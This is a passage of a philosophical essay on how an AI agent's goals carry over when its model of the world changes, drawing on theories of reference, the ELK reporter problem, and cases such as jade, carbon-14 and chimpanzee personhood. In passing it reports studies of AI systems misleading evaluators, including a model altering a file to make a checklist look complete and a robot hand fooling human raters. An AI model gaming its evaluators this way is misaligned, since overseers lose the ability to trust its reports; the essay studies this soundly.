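Training a reporter supports Lewis's answer. A penalty on computing time is a number that the training process calculates from the reporter's operation, not a sentence, so the reporter can't lower it by giving "time" a new meaning. In each ELK counterexample, some bad reporter satisfies the condition as its designers wrote it and incurs a smaller penalty than the honest one. The designers can respond by finding a better condition, whereas Putnam's argument, if it worked, would apply to every condition in advance.

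The analogy also fails because a reporter has to be found by training. Putnam needed only to show that another interpretation exists, and having the right number of things is enough for that. A reporter has a limited size, learns from limited data, and must keep giving the right answers on new videos. Arbitrary reshufflings would probably fail there, just as the most flexible maps in Sutter and colleagues' experiments failed on new names. The human simulator is dangerous because it follows a simple rule that continues to predict what people will say.

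Finally, the interpretations in Putnam's permutation argument all make the same whole sentences true, so an agent could use any of them without changing its behaviour. The direct translator and the human simulator, however, give different answers about whether the diamond is in the vault.

It may help to require only that the reporter translate what the predictor represents, even if that means repeating the predictor's mistakes. If the predictor wrongly predicts that the diamond will be safe, a reporter that always gave true answers would need information the predictor lacks, and training it would amount to automating science. With the weaker requirement, we could train the reporter on the judgments of experts who study the insides of neural networks, instead of asking people about the vault. The experts would examine a part of the predictor and say what it represents, and the reporter would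 learn their methods. It would also learn their systematic errors, and experts can't yet interpret large networks well enough to provide the training data. But the reporter would at least have to use information about how the predictor works.

### Linear translations

Lang and Forré treat both the translation and the simulation as useful information. In their theory, a person's ontology is a function $\lambda$ that gives the amount of each feature that an AI's behaviour $\xi$ really has. A second function, $\epsilon$, gives the amount that the person *believes* is there after making an observation $o$. The person values the features according to a list of weights $R$, so the behaviour's real value and the person's feedback are

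$$G(\xi) = \langle \lambda(\xi), R \rangle \qquad\qquad G_{\mathcal{O}}(o) = \langle \epsilon(o), R \rangle$$

where the brackets mean multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. An ideal direct translator would report $\lambda$ and a human simulator would report $\epsilon$. An AI that knows both can attribute the feedback to what the person believed, work out the weights, and apply them to what really happened.

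Their example is a person who rates computer code. Four features matter: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. With invented weights of −5, −2, 1 and 2, the scores would be:

| Block of code | Features the person believes it has | Person's score | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| C | (0, 3, 0, 2) | −2 | −2 |
| D | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | −3 |

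Block D contains a vulnerability that the person has missed. From these scores an AI can work out the last three weights, but not the first, because the person never believes there is a vulnerability. A first weight of +1 would fit the feedback perfectly, and with that weight the AI would write vulnerable code on purpose. If we add a block E with the features (1, 0, 0, 1), in which the person notices the vulnerability and gives a score of −3, the first weight has to be −5. The AI can then also conclude that block D is worth −3, although the person still likes it.

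The theory also precisely defines the linear translation that lets an AI work with its own features instead of the person's. Let $\hat\lambda$ and $\hat\epsilon$ be the real and believed amounts of the AI's features. A linear ontology translation is a linear map $\Psi$ such that $\Psi(\hat\lambda(\xi)) = \lambda(\xi)$ for all behaviour. It is compatible with the person's beliefs if $\Psi(\hat\epsilon(o)) = \epsilon(o)$ as well. The same map has to work for both, so "vulnerability" must mean the same thing in the code as in the person's beliefs. Sparse autoencoders are part of why Lang and Forré hope that such a map exists, because they use a linear map to turn a language model's internal state into features people can often interpret.

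The theory would be empty without some restriction on the features. Lang and Forré point out that a single feature called "goodness" can represent any values and any feedback, but the AI would already need to know the person's values to know how much goodness a given behaviour has. Restricting the weights can also help. In another of their examples, a person watches from below as a robot hand presses a button on a two-by-two grid, and can't tell certain mirror-image positions apart. The AI can't determine the weights if it allows that the person might value these positions differently, but it can if it assumes that mirror images have equal value and that only presses of the button matter.

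The theory relies on a large assumption about reference. Lang and Forré assume there is a fact about how much of the feature is present, even when the person cannot work out this amount, $\lambda$. For instance, the behaviour could be an attempt to prove a mathematical conjecture, and the feature could be whether the proof is correct. The assumption seems right for a proof, because "correct" has a precise meaning that doesn't depend on what any one person can check. But for "healthy" or "fair", the rules of reference give different values of $\lambda$ in unfamiliar cases, and they differ over which value is the true one.

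### Who has the answer key?

Experiments on misleading behaviour avoid this problem because the experimenters have another way to find the right answer. Lang and Forré describe several. In a 2017 experiment by Dario Amodei and colleagues, people watching videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. The experimenters could check what had happened from the positions of the hand and ball in the simulation. In a 2024 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, an artificial overseer couldn't tell whether an agent had reached a diamond or a ghost, and the agent learned to approach the ghost. In that experiment, "diamond" referred to whatever the programmers had labelled as the diamond.

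Denison and colleagues showed a language model altering a file to make a checklist look complete to an artificial evaluator. The answer key was the list of tasks the model had actually done. When Sutter and colleagues tested whether a language model's internal state matched an algorithm, they wrote the algorithm themselves, so they knew what each of its variables should contain. All these experiments rely on a rule of reference, usually that a term means what the test's designers stipulated. That rule is reasonable for a test, but the experiments don't show whether a reporter would find the right referent in a model of the real world, where nobody has labelled the variables.

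Training a reporter in simulations, where the correct answers are known, has the same limitation. The Alignment Research Center doubts that anyone can build simulations that are realistic and varied enough. If the predictor also trains on the real world, the reporter might translate honestly in simulations but answer as a human would everywhere else.

Christiano and colleagues have no answer key for the vault either, so they need another way to judge whether the predictor "knows" that the diamond is gone. They list signs of knowledge without defining it. One sign is that some feature of the predictor's computation is robustly correlated with the diamond's presence, and that this correlation improves the predictor's predictions. This sign is already a causal theory of what the feature represents. To apply it, someone has to check that the correlation holds even when the camera is wrong, which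 means finding out where the diamond is without relying on the camera.

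## Cases in which the rules give different goals

When the diamond agent discovers the nucleus, all four rules of reference can give it the same goal, which is to make diamond out of atoms with six protons.

In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) calls this a change of granularity, because the new model describes the same environment in finer detail. Pärnpuu gives chemical bonds as one example of an easy case, in which a bridge law links the old term to a new one.

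Other changes of granularity have no bridge law. Different combinations of genes can produce blue eyes, so an agent can't equate blue eyes with any single combination. An agent that knew about only one of the genes involved wouldn't notice the problem. Pärnpuu classes this as multiple realisability and considers it harder than the cases with bridge laws. The rules of reference also begin to give different goals in such cases.

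### Two minerals called jade

People use the word "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose an agent has the goal of owning as much jade as possible, and its designers thought jade was a single mineral. It holds ten pieces of each. An imaginary process would turn all its nephrite into jadeite, but four pieces would be lost along the way. Whether the agent should use the process depends on what counts as jade:

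| What counts as jade | Pieces before | Pieces after | Use the process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both minerals | 20 | 16 | No |
| Only jadeite | 10 | 16 | Yes |
| Only nephrite | 10 | 0 | No |

Under the descriptive rule, jadeite and nephrite probably both count as jade, since each fits a description such as "a hard stone, good for carving". But the American Museum of Natural History's *Jade by any other name* describes jadeite as somewhat harder than nephrite. If the agent accepts only the best match and treats a harder stone as a better match, only jadeite counts.

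Causal history can support any of the three counts, depending on where the history starts. According to the museum, Spanish conquistadors learned in the sixteenth century of a stone that Mesoamericans wore as an amulet against colic. They called it "stone of the loin", and a misprint in the French translation produced the word "jade". The Penn Museum recounts that the French mineralogist Augustin Damour later named the Central American type of jade "jadeite". A history that starts with this baptism supports counting only jadeite.

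By the middle of the seventeenth century, however, the American sources had disappeared. Europeans had forgotten the stone, and they began using its name for carvings from China, which were traditionally made of nephrite. If this was a new baptism, only nephrite counts as jade, but an agent that starts from stones its designers bought in a modern shop may well find both nephrite and jadeite.

To apply the causal-role rule, the agent needs a theory of what jade does. Jadeite and nephrite both come close to realising a carver's theory of how the stone behaves under a tool. Lewis would conclude that a term with two realisers names nothing, though a more permissive agent could count both. If the agent instead stores the theory behind the Spanish name, on which jade cures colic, neither mineral realises it, because no stone cures colic.

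For the naturalness rule, suppose it takes 30 symbols to define either mineral, so it takes 61 to define "jadeite or nephrite". The designers have labelled ten pieces of each as jade, and have included enough other stones to rule out anything broader. A definition's score is its length plus $\lambda$ for each error, and the lowest score wins. One mineral alone scores $30 + 10\lambda$, because it leaves out ten of the samples. Counting both scores 61, which is lower when $\lambda$ is above 3.1. Below that, jadeite and nephrite tie, and the agent has no basis for choosing between them, although the choice determines whether it uses the process.

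### Partial denotation

In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), Hartry Field suggests another way to treat terms like this. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field thinks there is sometimes no fact about which of two things a term refers to, and that we should then say it partially refers to both. His example is "mass" as Newtonians used it. They believed both that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass, and that a body's mass doesn't depend on its speed, which is true only of rest mass.

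On Field's account, which he calls partial denotation, a sentence is true if it is true on every candidate referent, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. "The process will give the agent more jade" is true if "jade" refers to jadeite and false if it refers to nephrite, so it is neither true nor false.

A cautious agent could act only when the action is an improvement under both candidates, but it would then tend to keep whatever it already had. It would refuse the process. If it had instead started with sixteen pieces of jadeite, it would also have refused to swap them for ten of each mineral, because it would have ended up with less jadeite.

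To get a decision, the designers could add weights, which Field's account doesn't include. Let a piece of jadeite be worth $p$ and a piece of nephrite $1-p$. The agent's holdings are worth $10p + 10(1-p) = 10$ before the process and $16p$ after it, so it accepts only if

$$p > \frac{10}{16} = 0.625$$

With equal weights, it refuses. Equal weights lead to the same choices as counting both minerals, because every piece of either mineral is then worth one half.

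### Decisions about jade

Further research into what "jade" means may not settle $p$. Laporte argues that in many such cases there is no existing fact about the word's meaning to discover. Samples often turn out to belong to several plausible kinds, and scientists then refine the word's meaning by choosing one. He still accepts a version of the causal theory, because he thinks a theory of reference should allow for whatever indeterminacy a language has.

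One of Laporte's main examples is the Chinese word for jade, which in his account referred only to nephrite for thousands of years. When jadeite arrived, craftsmen knew nephrite so well that they immediately recognised the new stone as a different mineral. The case is a real-life version of Twin Earth, and on Putnam's view they should have refused to call jadeite jade. After a period of debate and uncertainty, they extended the word to cover it. Laporte thinks either decision would have been legitimate.

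Speakers don't decide such cases consistently, either. "Topaz" originally applied only to yellow stones, and people extended it to blue stones with basically the same structure. But "ruby" still applies only to red stones, even though stones of other colours have the same structure. The facts do limit these decisions. Biologists could have decided that whales were fish, but not that they were rodents.

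Two sources give reasons to be cautious about the jade example. The Penn Museum instead describes the Chinese word *yu* as a very general term for hard stone carvings of any kind. An agent that followed that usage would get no credit for uncarved stones of either mineral. In his 2004 review of Laporte's book, Neil Levy points out that Chinese speakers sometimes distinguish the two minerals. Calling both "jade" may then be no more significant than calling koalas "bears", and strictly speaking only nephrite would be jade.

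If Laporte is right, though, an agent with a goal about jade could have learned everything about both minerals before the craftsmen decided and still not have known which to collect. At best, it could have predicted their decision.

### Whether carbon-14 is carbon

Jadeite and nephrite are both common among the things people call jade. But only about one in a trillion carbon atoms in the air is carbon-14, and diamonds from the Earth's mantle contain practically none. Samples of diamond therefore give the agent almost no evidence about whether carbon-14 counts.

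A description written before anyone knew about isotopes might exclude carbon-14. In *Notes to Philosophy of Chemistry*, Weisberg, Needham and Hendry quote an 1869 passage in which Dmitri Mendeleev holds that an atomic weight belongs to carbon itself, rather than to coal or diamond. If the programmers' description of carbon includes an atomic weight of 12, carbon-14 doesn't meet that condition, so the strict rule excludes it. The cluster rule may still include it despite the mismatch.

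Carbon-14 fits the causal role of carbon very well. Frederick Soddy, who introduced the term "isotope", described isotopes as chemically identical, differing only in the few physical properties that depend directly on mass. But carbon-14 is radioactive, and half of any quantity turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. If the old theory held that elements are permanent, carbon-14 fits the role less well than ordinary carbon.

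The historical rule includes carbon-14 only if it is the same element as the atoms in the samples. Chemists now define an element by its number of protons, so it is. However, *What is a chemical element?* (2017) rejects the official definition, arguing that different isotopes belong to different elements. On that view, even the samples are a mixture of elements, because about 1% of natural carbon is carbon-13. The naturalness rule, as before, includes carbon-14.

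Whether carbon-14 counts makes almost no difference to an agent that only gathers carbon. But neutrons can turn nitrogen into carbon-14, and most of the air is nitrogen. An agent has no reason to make carbon-14 unless it counts. If it does, an agent that had used up the carbon within reach might start converting the nitrogen in the atmosphere, and each tonne could become about a tonne of diamond, at least until it decayed. Most of what the agent produced could then be an isotope that hardly appeared in the samples.

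### Goals about ancestor spirits

Suppose the people of a village justify almost everything they value by saying that it pleases their ancestors, whose spirits they think are still around. They believe the ancestors want them to share food, look after the old and never marry outsiders. The villagers build an agent with the goal of making the ancestors happy, and the agent then learns that there are no spirits.

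A villager who made the same discovery could respond in several ways:

- Give up the values that depended on the spirits, and pursue only the others.
- Value all the same things, but for other reasons.
- Keep the goal of pleasing the ancestors in a more abstract sense, perhaps by doing what they would have wanted.
- Keep most of the old values, but revise those that the belief in spirits had distorted, such as the ban on marrying outsiders.

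The strict descriptive rule seems to lead to the first response, because nothing in the agent's best model fits the description of a spirit. But if the agent has no other goal, then like the agent that wanted basic carbon atoms, it will keep acting for the sake of any improbable worlds that do contain spirits.

Under the historical rule, a term will nearly always refer to something. In *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, Hao mentions the accusation that the causal theory makes reference too easy, and this case shows why. The villagers' talk of a grandmother's spirit goes back to the grandmother, so the agent could carry out the wishes she had when she was alive, which is close to the third response. But the talk may also go back to dreams people had about her after she died, and then the agent's goal might be to cause more of those dreams.

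Under the causal-role rule, the agent would look for whatever does what the spirits supposedly did. If the villagers believed that the spirits helped people who kept the customs, the closest match may be the neighbours, who do help such people. Under the naturalness rule, the agent might settle on "whatever custom requires", which fits every example of what pleases the ancestors. It would then enforce the ban on marrying outsiders.

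None of the rules leads to the second response, because sharing food for its own sake isn't something the word "ancestors" could refer to. Pärnpuu describes a Christian who loses her faith but goes on helping the poor, now out of common decency. To do the same, an agent would need a record of the particular things its designers valued, separate from their reasons for valuing them. A new referent for an old term wouldn't be enough. The fourth response would also require a standard for deciding which values the false belief had distorted.

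### Witches and disease

Pärnpuu also imagines someone in the Middle Ages building a machine to eradicate disease and telling it that witches cause disease. The machine starts killing as many witches as possible, then finds that disease is as common as before. Pärnpuu calls this a warrantless goal and finds it hard to imagine what would justify a change from "witches cause diseases" to "bacteria and viruses cause diseases".

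The causal-role rule could justify the change. If a witch is whatever causes disease, "witch" refers to bacteria and viruses, and the machine should take up medicine. But this works only if the designers store that clause alone. If they also store the belief that witches are people who cast spells, bacteria do not come close to realising the theory. Under the historical rule, the word probably refers to the people the villagers accused, and a machine with the goal of eradicating witches would go on killing them.

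*Reference Failure and Scientific Realism* (Cummiskey, 1992) argues that only a hybrid of the causal and descriptive theories can account for terms that fail to refer. An agent using a hybrid rule could trace a term back to its source and then check the source against a short description. The people accused of witchcraft didn't cause disease, so "witch" would refer to nothing. The agent could then at least report that its goal had failed.

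The description still has to remain true when theories change, or the hybrid would rule out carbon because its atoms turned out to have parts. Hao argues that a causal description can remain exactly true if it includes the relevant experimental conditions, much as the clause about flames and temperature needed an exception for melting and boiling. This is harder for spirits, because nobody has described an experiment in which they have a reliable effect.

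### What makes the rules diverge

Here are the verdicts of the four rules, with the discovery of the nucleus for comparison:

| Discovery | Description | Causal history | Causal role | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon atoms have nuclei | Six-proton atoms, unless "basic" has too much weight | Six-proton atoms | Six-proton atoms | Six-proton atoms |
| Jade is two minerals | Both, or only jadeite | Jadeite, nephrite or both, depending on the baptism | Both, or nothing | Both if errors are expensive, otherwise a tie |
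| Carbon has isotopes | Excludes carbon-14 if atomic weight is essential | Depends on what "same element" means | Includes carbon-14, unless carbon has to be permanent | Includes carbon-14 |
| There are no ancestor spirits | Nothing | The dead, or dreams about them | Perhaps the neighbours | Perhaps whatever custom requires |

In *Theory-Dependent Terms*, Papineau (1996) accepts that definitions of theoretical terms are imprecise, because nothing seems to decide which assumptions belong in them. But he argues that it is usually still determinate what the terms refer to. In the case of the nucleus, for example, the same atoms fit the description, make up the samples, play the causal role and form a simple category, so it hardly matters which of these the agent relies on.

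The rules give different goals when a discovery separates these things. Finer detail doesn't always separate them, since the nucleus and the two kinds of jade were both discovered by looking in finer detail. A discovery can also separate them without adding finer detail. Pärnpuu adapts de Blanc's corridor into a four-by-four grid in which the agent can move only along the second row. Its goal is to reach the right end. It then learns that the first row has a fifth square, which it can't reach. The end of its own row still has the same causal role, because moving right from there has no effect. But if the goal was described as "the square furthest to the right", only the fifth square fits.

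How much the difference matters also depends on what the agent can do. Pärnpuu's hardest category is incommensurability, where two theories' concepts have no straightforward logical connection. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued that Newton's and Einstein's theories are incommensurable. But at the speed of the Earth in its orbit, rest mass and relativistic mass differ by only about five parts in a billion, so an agent could use either for most purposes. At 87% of the speed of light, relativistic mass is twice rest mass. An agent with the goal of having as much mass as possible could double its score by accelerating what it already had to that speed if "mass" meant relativistic mass, but would gain nothing by doing so if "mass" meant rest mass.

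## Whether choosing a rule of reference is a value judgment

Whether the diamond agent has a reason to convert the nitrogen in the atmosphere depends on whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Somebody has to choose the rule that decides this, and the choice may look like a technical matter for chemists or linguists. The argument that it is a value judgment has three premises:

1. In some situations that the agent can reach, different rules of reference give it different goals.
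2. No non-evaluative fact selects one rule as the right one for carrying a goal into a new ontology.
3. If a choice changes what an agent pursues, and no non-evaluative fact settles it, the choice is a value judgment.

A non-evaluative fact is one that people can state without saying what is good or worth wanting, such as the number of protons in a carbon atom or the history of a word.

Jade and carbon-14 support the claim that the rules give different goals. Different utilities alone would not be enough, because doubling every utility changes nothing that an agent does. Two rules $r$ and $q$ have to rank some pair of available actions differently:

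$$EU_r(a) > EU_r(b) \quad\text{but}\quad EU_q(a) < EU_q(b)$$

The process that turned ten pieces of nephrite into six of jadeite was such a case. Using it was better if only jadeite was jade, and worse if both minerals were.

One objection to the last premise is that an unsettled choice may be arbitrary, so the programmers could toss a coin. But tossing a coin makes sense only if either result would be acceptable, and whether an agent may convert the atmosphere is hardly a neutral question. Programmers who never notice the choice make no judgment, so the premise is better read as a claim about what could justify the choice. On that reading, most of the disagreement is about whether some fact selects a rule.

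### Whether beliefs exist

The philosopher Stephen Stich came to this problem through a debate about whether beliefs and desires exist. Eliminativists argue that beliefs and desires do not exist because the theory they belong to, folk psychology, is badly wrong. Folk psychology is the everyday theory people use to explain each other's behaviour.

William Lycan pointed out that the eliminativist conclusion that there are no beliefs follows only on a descriptive theory of reference, under which "belief" refers to nothing because nothing fits the description. Lycan prefers a causal-historical theory and expects "belief" to refer to some inner state that carries information, even if that state has few of the properties people ascribe to beliefs. He and the eliminativists could therefore agree about all of psychology and still disagree about whether anyone believes anything.

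An agent with the goal of satisfying people's desires would face the same choice if it learned that folk psychology was badly wrong. Its goal would refer to nothing under the strict descriptive rule, while under the historical rule the agent would look for whatever inner states had led people to talk about desires and try to satisfy those.

According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Stich and His Critics*, Stich claimed in his book *Deconstructing the Mind* that no single account of reference is correct, and that there are only various relations between words and the world, which serve different theoretical purposes. He restates his reasons in *Replies to Critics*. A theory of reference might describe either folk semantics, the unspoken theory behind people's judgments about what words refer to, or a relation that some science needs. Stich suggested that linguistics, anthropology, evolutionary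 biology and the history of science might each need a different one. None of these sciences is meant to preserve a machine's goal when its ontology changes, so even if researchers in each one settled on a relation, the programmers would still have to decide which to borrow.

Bishop and Stich (1998), in *The Flight to Reference*, find a further gap in arguments like Lycan's and the eliminativists'. Both sides move from a claim about what a word refers to to a claim about what exists, and for this they need the principle

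$$x \text{ is a belief} \iff \text{“belief” refers to } x$$

Any relation must satisfy this principle and others like it to count as reference. The descriptive and causal-historical relations pick out different things, so at most one of them can satisfy these principles. Bishop and Stich know of no one who has tried to show that either does.

Some philosophers, whom Bishop and Stich call deflationists, hold that principles such as "'carbon' refers to carbon" are all there is to reference. That would fill the gap, but such a principle wouldn't help an agent whose new model contains nothing labelled "carbon".

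Stich no longer thinks that the existence of beliefs depends on which theory of reference is correct, so his work doesn't support the idea that people can bring beliefs into existence by choosing a theory. Programmers, however, have to settle more than what exists. They can connect a goal to a new model by any relation they like, whether or not it satisfies the principle, but they can't claim that the nature of reference forced their choice.

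### The Gödel surveys

Philosophers usually test a theory of reference against what competent speakers would say about real and imaginary cases. *Against Arguments from Reference* (Mallon, Machery and colleagues, 2009) argues that this method may not select a single theory, because speakers disagree about the cases.

Their evidence comes from surveys they published in 2004. Students in the United States and Hong Kong read stories based on Kripke's example of Gödel and Schmidt. In one story, John has heard nothing about Gödel except that he proved the theorem, which was really Schmidt's work. The students had to choose whether John, when he says "Gödel", is talking about the person who really made the discovery or the person who claimed credit for it. The first answer fits a descriptive theory and the second a causal-historical one.

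Everyone read the stories in English, which was also the language of teaching at the University of Hong Kong. Across two studies and four stories, the results were:

| Students | Answer most of them gave to each story | Size of the minority |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Causal-historical | As high as 45% for one story |
| Hong Kong | Descriptive | Over 30% for some stories |

Mallon and colleagues had expected such a difference, because earlier research suggested that East Asians rely more on similarity when they classify things and Westerners more on causation.

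For an agent's designers, disagreement within each group may matter more than the difference between groups. If 55% of Americans give one answer and 45% give the other, two Americans picked at random will disagree with probability $2 \times 0.55 \times 0.45$, or about one half. A team of programmers from a single university could easily disagree about what their own words refer to.

The surveys are still weak evidence about a goal such as making diamond. They tested only names of people, and Mallon and colleagues say that researchers should also test words for natural kinds. Stich himself cautions that the findings need to prove robust. *In Defense of a Kripkean Dogma*, by Ichikawa, Maitra and Weatherson, accepts that observation can decide between the two theories. But it argues that the Gödel case isn't the right test and matters much less to the argument against descriptive theories than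 the survey researchers assume. Machery, Mallon and colleagues replied that most of these criticisms miss their argument.

Pinder (2017), in *The Explication Defence of Arguments from Reference*, thinks that critics of the surveys have not shown how anyone could justify assuming a particular theory of reference. He proposes to justify such an assumption by explication, Carnap's method of replacing a vague concept with a more exact one that serves some purpose better. Programmers could use this method without surveying anyone, but they would have to start with a purpose. Here the purpose is for the agent to keep pursuing the right things, so they would still have to make a value judgment, though explication would make it explicit.

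Another response to the surveys is to let each person's words refer according to that person's own intuitions. The same line of code could then set different goals depending on who typed it. Mallon and colleagues add that people don't know which intuitions they have until they consider the cases. Nearly all philosophers accepted descriptive theories before Kripke, yet many would probably have given causal-historical answers if they had heard the Gödel case in 1931. So asking programmers which theory of reference they accept is a poor way to find out what they mean.

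### Reference as a discovery

Michael Devitt thinks that researchers can discover the nature of reference as they discover the nature of anything else. He says they should start with examples that nobody disputes, such as the relation between "cat" and cats, look for what the examples have in common, and then show that this relation is useful to science. Ordinary judgments provide the starting point, but they can be wrong, as they were when people classed whales as fish.

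Stich objects that "cat" fits the descriptive and causal-historical theories equally well. To tell the theories apart, Devitt needs cases like Gödel and Twin Earth, and the surveys suggest that people disagree about Gödel. Devitt also allows that descriptive theories may be right for some words, such as "bachelor", and causal-historical theories for others. "Reference" would then cover two kinds of relation, as "jade" covers two kinds of stone. But a mineralogist can examine a disputed stone and determine which kind it is, whereas we can know that "phlogiston" has plenty of causal connections to oxygen and that nothing satisfies its description, and still not know which of these facts determines what the word refers to.

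A true theory of reference determines which rule an agent should use only if the agent *ought* to pursue whatever its words refer to, and that is an evaluative claim. Devitt may still be right, since linguists could find that one theory explains how every language works. But even if they found that "water" always refers to whatever liquid was in the original samples, engineers who wanted something to drink would have a reason to give their agent a different rule.

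Holding an agent to the words of its goal might be safer, because it could prevent the agent from deciding for itself what its makers really wanted. But anyone who chooses a rule for this reason is choosing it for its likely results, and so has to judge which results are good.

### What the designers had in mind

Frank Jackson thinks one relation does matter when philosophers ask what exists. He sees language as a conventional code that people use to make their thoughts public, and reference as part of that code. "Carbon" in a utility function would therefore refer to whatever the designers were thinking of when they wrote it.

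Stich replies that this only moves the problem, because he can go through the argument about beliefs silently and then has to ask what his *thoughts* about beliefs refer to. Similarly, a programmer thinking of carbon in 1900 had no thoughts about neutrons, so the content of the thought may not settle whether carbon-14 counts as carbon.

But designers have more in mind than this one thought. If they wanted diamonds for engagement rings, they presumably wouldn't want radioactive ones. A psychologist could discover this without caring about jewellery. Facts about people's preferences are non-evaluative in the sense used here, and they seem sufficient for selecting a rule.

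This is a serious problem for the argument, but it doesn't make the choice technical. We can use the designers' preferences to choose a rule only if we have already decided to serve the designers, rather than the agent's users or the people who breathe the air. Sometimes there is also no preference to discover. The craftsmen in Laporte's account of jade had to debate whether the new stone counted, and perhaps nothing in their minds beforehand determined the outcome.

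The objection does show that "value judgment" covers two situations. If the designers have a settled preference, the agent can find out what it is without making a judgment of its own. If they don't, someone has to form a new preference.

### Objective naturalness

Perhaps some categories really are more natural than others, and this determines which rule is correct. Williams treats the choice between ordinary and reshuffled interpretations as a convention, as long as whole sentences keep their truth conditions. When the choice would change what people can say, he gives a different kind of reason.

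Williams's example concerns words like "everything" and "nothing", which an interpretation might restrict to a limited collection of things. Wanting there to be no suffering at all is very different from wanting none within that collection. Williams argues that being able to think and desire without such restrictions is important to us, and that this is enough reason to adopt a theory of reference that allows it. This seems right, but the argument rests on what matters to people.

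Even if Sider is right that we should think in concepts that match the structure of the world, it doesn't follow that we should want only natural things. A merchant with a contract to supply diamonds until 2030 and glass afterwards has a reasonable interest in diaglass. The naturalness of diamond is good evidence that most people who say "diamond" don't mean diaglass, but it gives the merchant no reason to change the order.

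### Warmth

All four rules depend on the assumption that an agent should follow the words in its goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, starts instead with what people care about. His essay *Rescuing the utility function*, on the online reference site Arbital, is about what should happen to a value when people learn what the thing they value is made of.

He imagines people who value warmth for its own sake: they want the world to *be* warm, and wouldn't be satisfied with merely feeling warm. Scientists then discover that heat is the disordered kinetic energy of particles. Imagining particles bouncing around gives people no feeling of warmth, so some of them conclude that there is no real warmth and that the universe is a cold place. Others conclude that hot water is still warm and that its warmth consists of moving particles. They train themselves to imagine warmth whenever they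 think about the particles.

Both groups accept the same physics. Yudkowsky argues that "There is really no such thing as heat" is therefore a normative claim here, roughly that heat is worth caring about only if it is a basic part of the universe. He defends a different norm, that if X turns out to consist of Y, we should by default feel about Y as we felt about X. He calls this rescuing the utility function.

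Someone who has just heard the news and feels torn could become either of two agents:

- An agent that drops the value no longer cares about warmth, and has no wish to start caring again.
- An agent that rebinds the value cares about disordered kinetic energy as it used to care about warmth, and has no wish to stop.

Both are reflectively consistent, in that neither wants to change its own values, so the torn person can't use consistency to decide which to become. Yudkowsky instead appeals to people who are still undecided, who can see that it isn't very sensible to end up valuing nothing because the universe didn't match their first picture of it. He doesn't claim to have a proof that would convert an agent that has dropped the value.

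The example supports the argument in a way that the disputes about reference don't, because it shows that finding a word's referent doesn't by itself transfer the value to it. Someone could agree that "warmth" refers to kinetic energy and reply that in that case warmth isn't worth having.

People also have some protection against choosing badly. Yudkowsky suggests we may be lucky that we can't rewrite our own minds. A person who comes to believe that warmth is worthless still has the old feelings and may come back to them, whereas an agent that deleted the term for warmth from its utility function would have nothing left that would lead it to restore the term.

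### Caloric

Now suppose that before these people learned about kinetic energy, they believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and decided that this fluid was what made warm things good. Physicists then show that there is no such fluid. The people could still give up on warmth, but they now have two ways to keep something of the value. They could look for the nearest thing to caloric, which Yudkowsky suggests might be electricity. Or they could go back to the feeling about warmth that they had before they believed in caloric, and rebind that to kinetic energy.

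Yudkowsky finds going back to the feeling more appealing, because a factual mistake led people to value the fluid. The descriptive rule without a threshold would instead apply the word "caloric" to whatever best fits "a fluid that flows between bodies", which might well be electricity. The causal-historical rule might do better, because moving particles caused the observations that gave rise to talk of caloric. But going back to the feeling requires a record of what people cared about before they used the word, not a way of interpreting it. People still have the feeling, whereas an agent with only the instruction to maximise caloric has nothing earlier to go back to.

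Following what the makers cared about therefore seems better than following their words, at least when the words came from a mistake. But it still requires a value judgment, because someone has to decide how far back to trace what they cared about. Yudkowsky imagines Alice, who believes in private property and learns that her possessions are made of atoms and that her body constantly exchanges atoms with the air. She could work out a new theory from her basic feelings about ownership and about people deserving rewards for their efforts. But her original theory didn't depend on any false belief about atoms, so she may prefer to keep it and accept that the atoms she owns will change.

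Other values leave nothing to go back to. Yudkowsky describes aliens who are born with the sense that their Hive Queen knows everything and that whatever she commands is right. If they discover that she doesn't know everything, they can't recover an earlier feeling, because this one was there from the start. They might decide to obey any queen who knows a great deal, or try to build one who knows more. (He thinks they would more likely ask the queen what to do.)

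He leaves open which explicit moral theories an AI should preserve if it tries to work out what people would want with better information. Many such theories are incoherent or cruel, which is a reason to go back to simpler feelings. But people may have reached some of their best convictions through mistakes. For instance, Christian beliefs about souls helped bring about opposition to slavery. If those beliefs are false, an agent that undid every conclusion resting on a factual mistake might discard the opposition to slavery.

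### Chimpanzees

Nearly everyone would want to rebind the value placed on warmth, and would agree on what to rebind it to. Rebinding "person" is much harder, because we are used to caring about whole human minds and then learn that minds have parts, some of which other animals share. Chimpanzees plan and show empathy, but they have smaller frontal cortexes than we do and no recursive language, in which sentences can contain other sentences.

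Suppose an agent has the goal of preventing the suffering of persons, and knows everything there is to know about both species' brains. To use the goal in its new model, it has to replace "person" with some arrangement of brain regions and abilities. If it has enough medicine to relieve the pain of either ten humans or a thousand chimpanzees, the definition decides whom it treats:

| What the agent requires of a person | Persons it helps by treating the humans | Persons it helps by treating the chimpanzees |
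|---|---|---|
| Planning, empathy and recursive language | 10 | 0 |
| Planning and empathy | 10 | 1,000 |

More neuroscience won't help, because the agent already knows all of it. The rules of reference won't settle the matter acceptably either. If every sample of a person was human, the historical rule excludes chimpanzees when $K$ is "species" and may include them when $K$ is "kind of mind". The naturalness rule might favour whichever definition is shorter, but a definition's length is a poor reason to ignore a thousand animals in pain. A programmer who chose that rule for its simplicity would have answered a moral question, perhaps without noticing.

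If an agent's goal mentions only persons, deciding what "person" refers to also decides whether the agent cares about chimpanzees, because anything the word doesn't cover gets no weight. This is true even if "person" in English simply refers to human beings and leaves open whether to care about chimpanzees.

Whether carbon-14 is carbon is the same kind of question. The agent can know everything about carbon-14's neutrons and still have to decide whether it counts as carbon. The question seems less moral only because people don't usually care which isotope is in a diamond, but they would care if converting the atmosphere depended on the answer.

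### Every translation, or only some

One could conclude from this that every translation of a goal into a new ontology is a value judgment or, more weakly, that only contested translations are.

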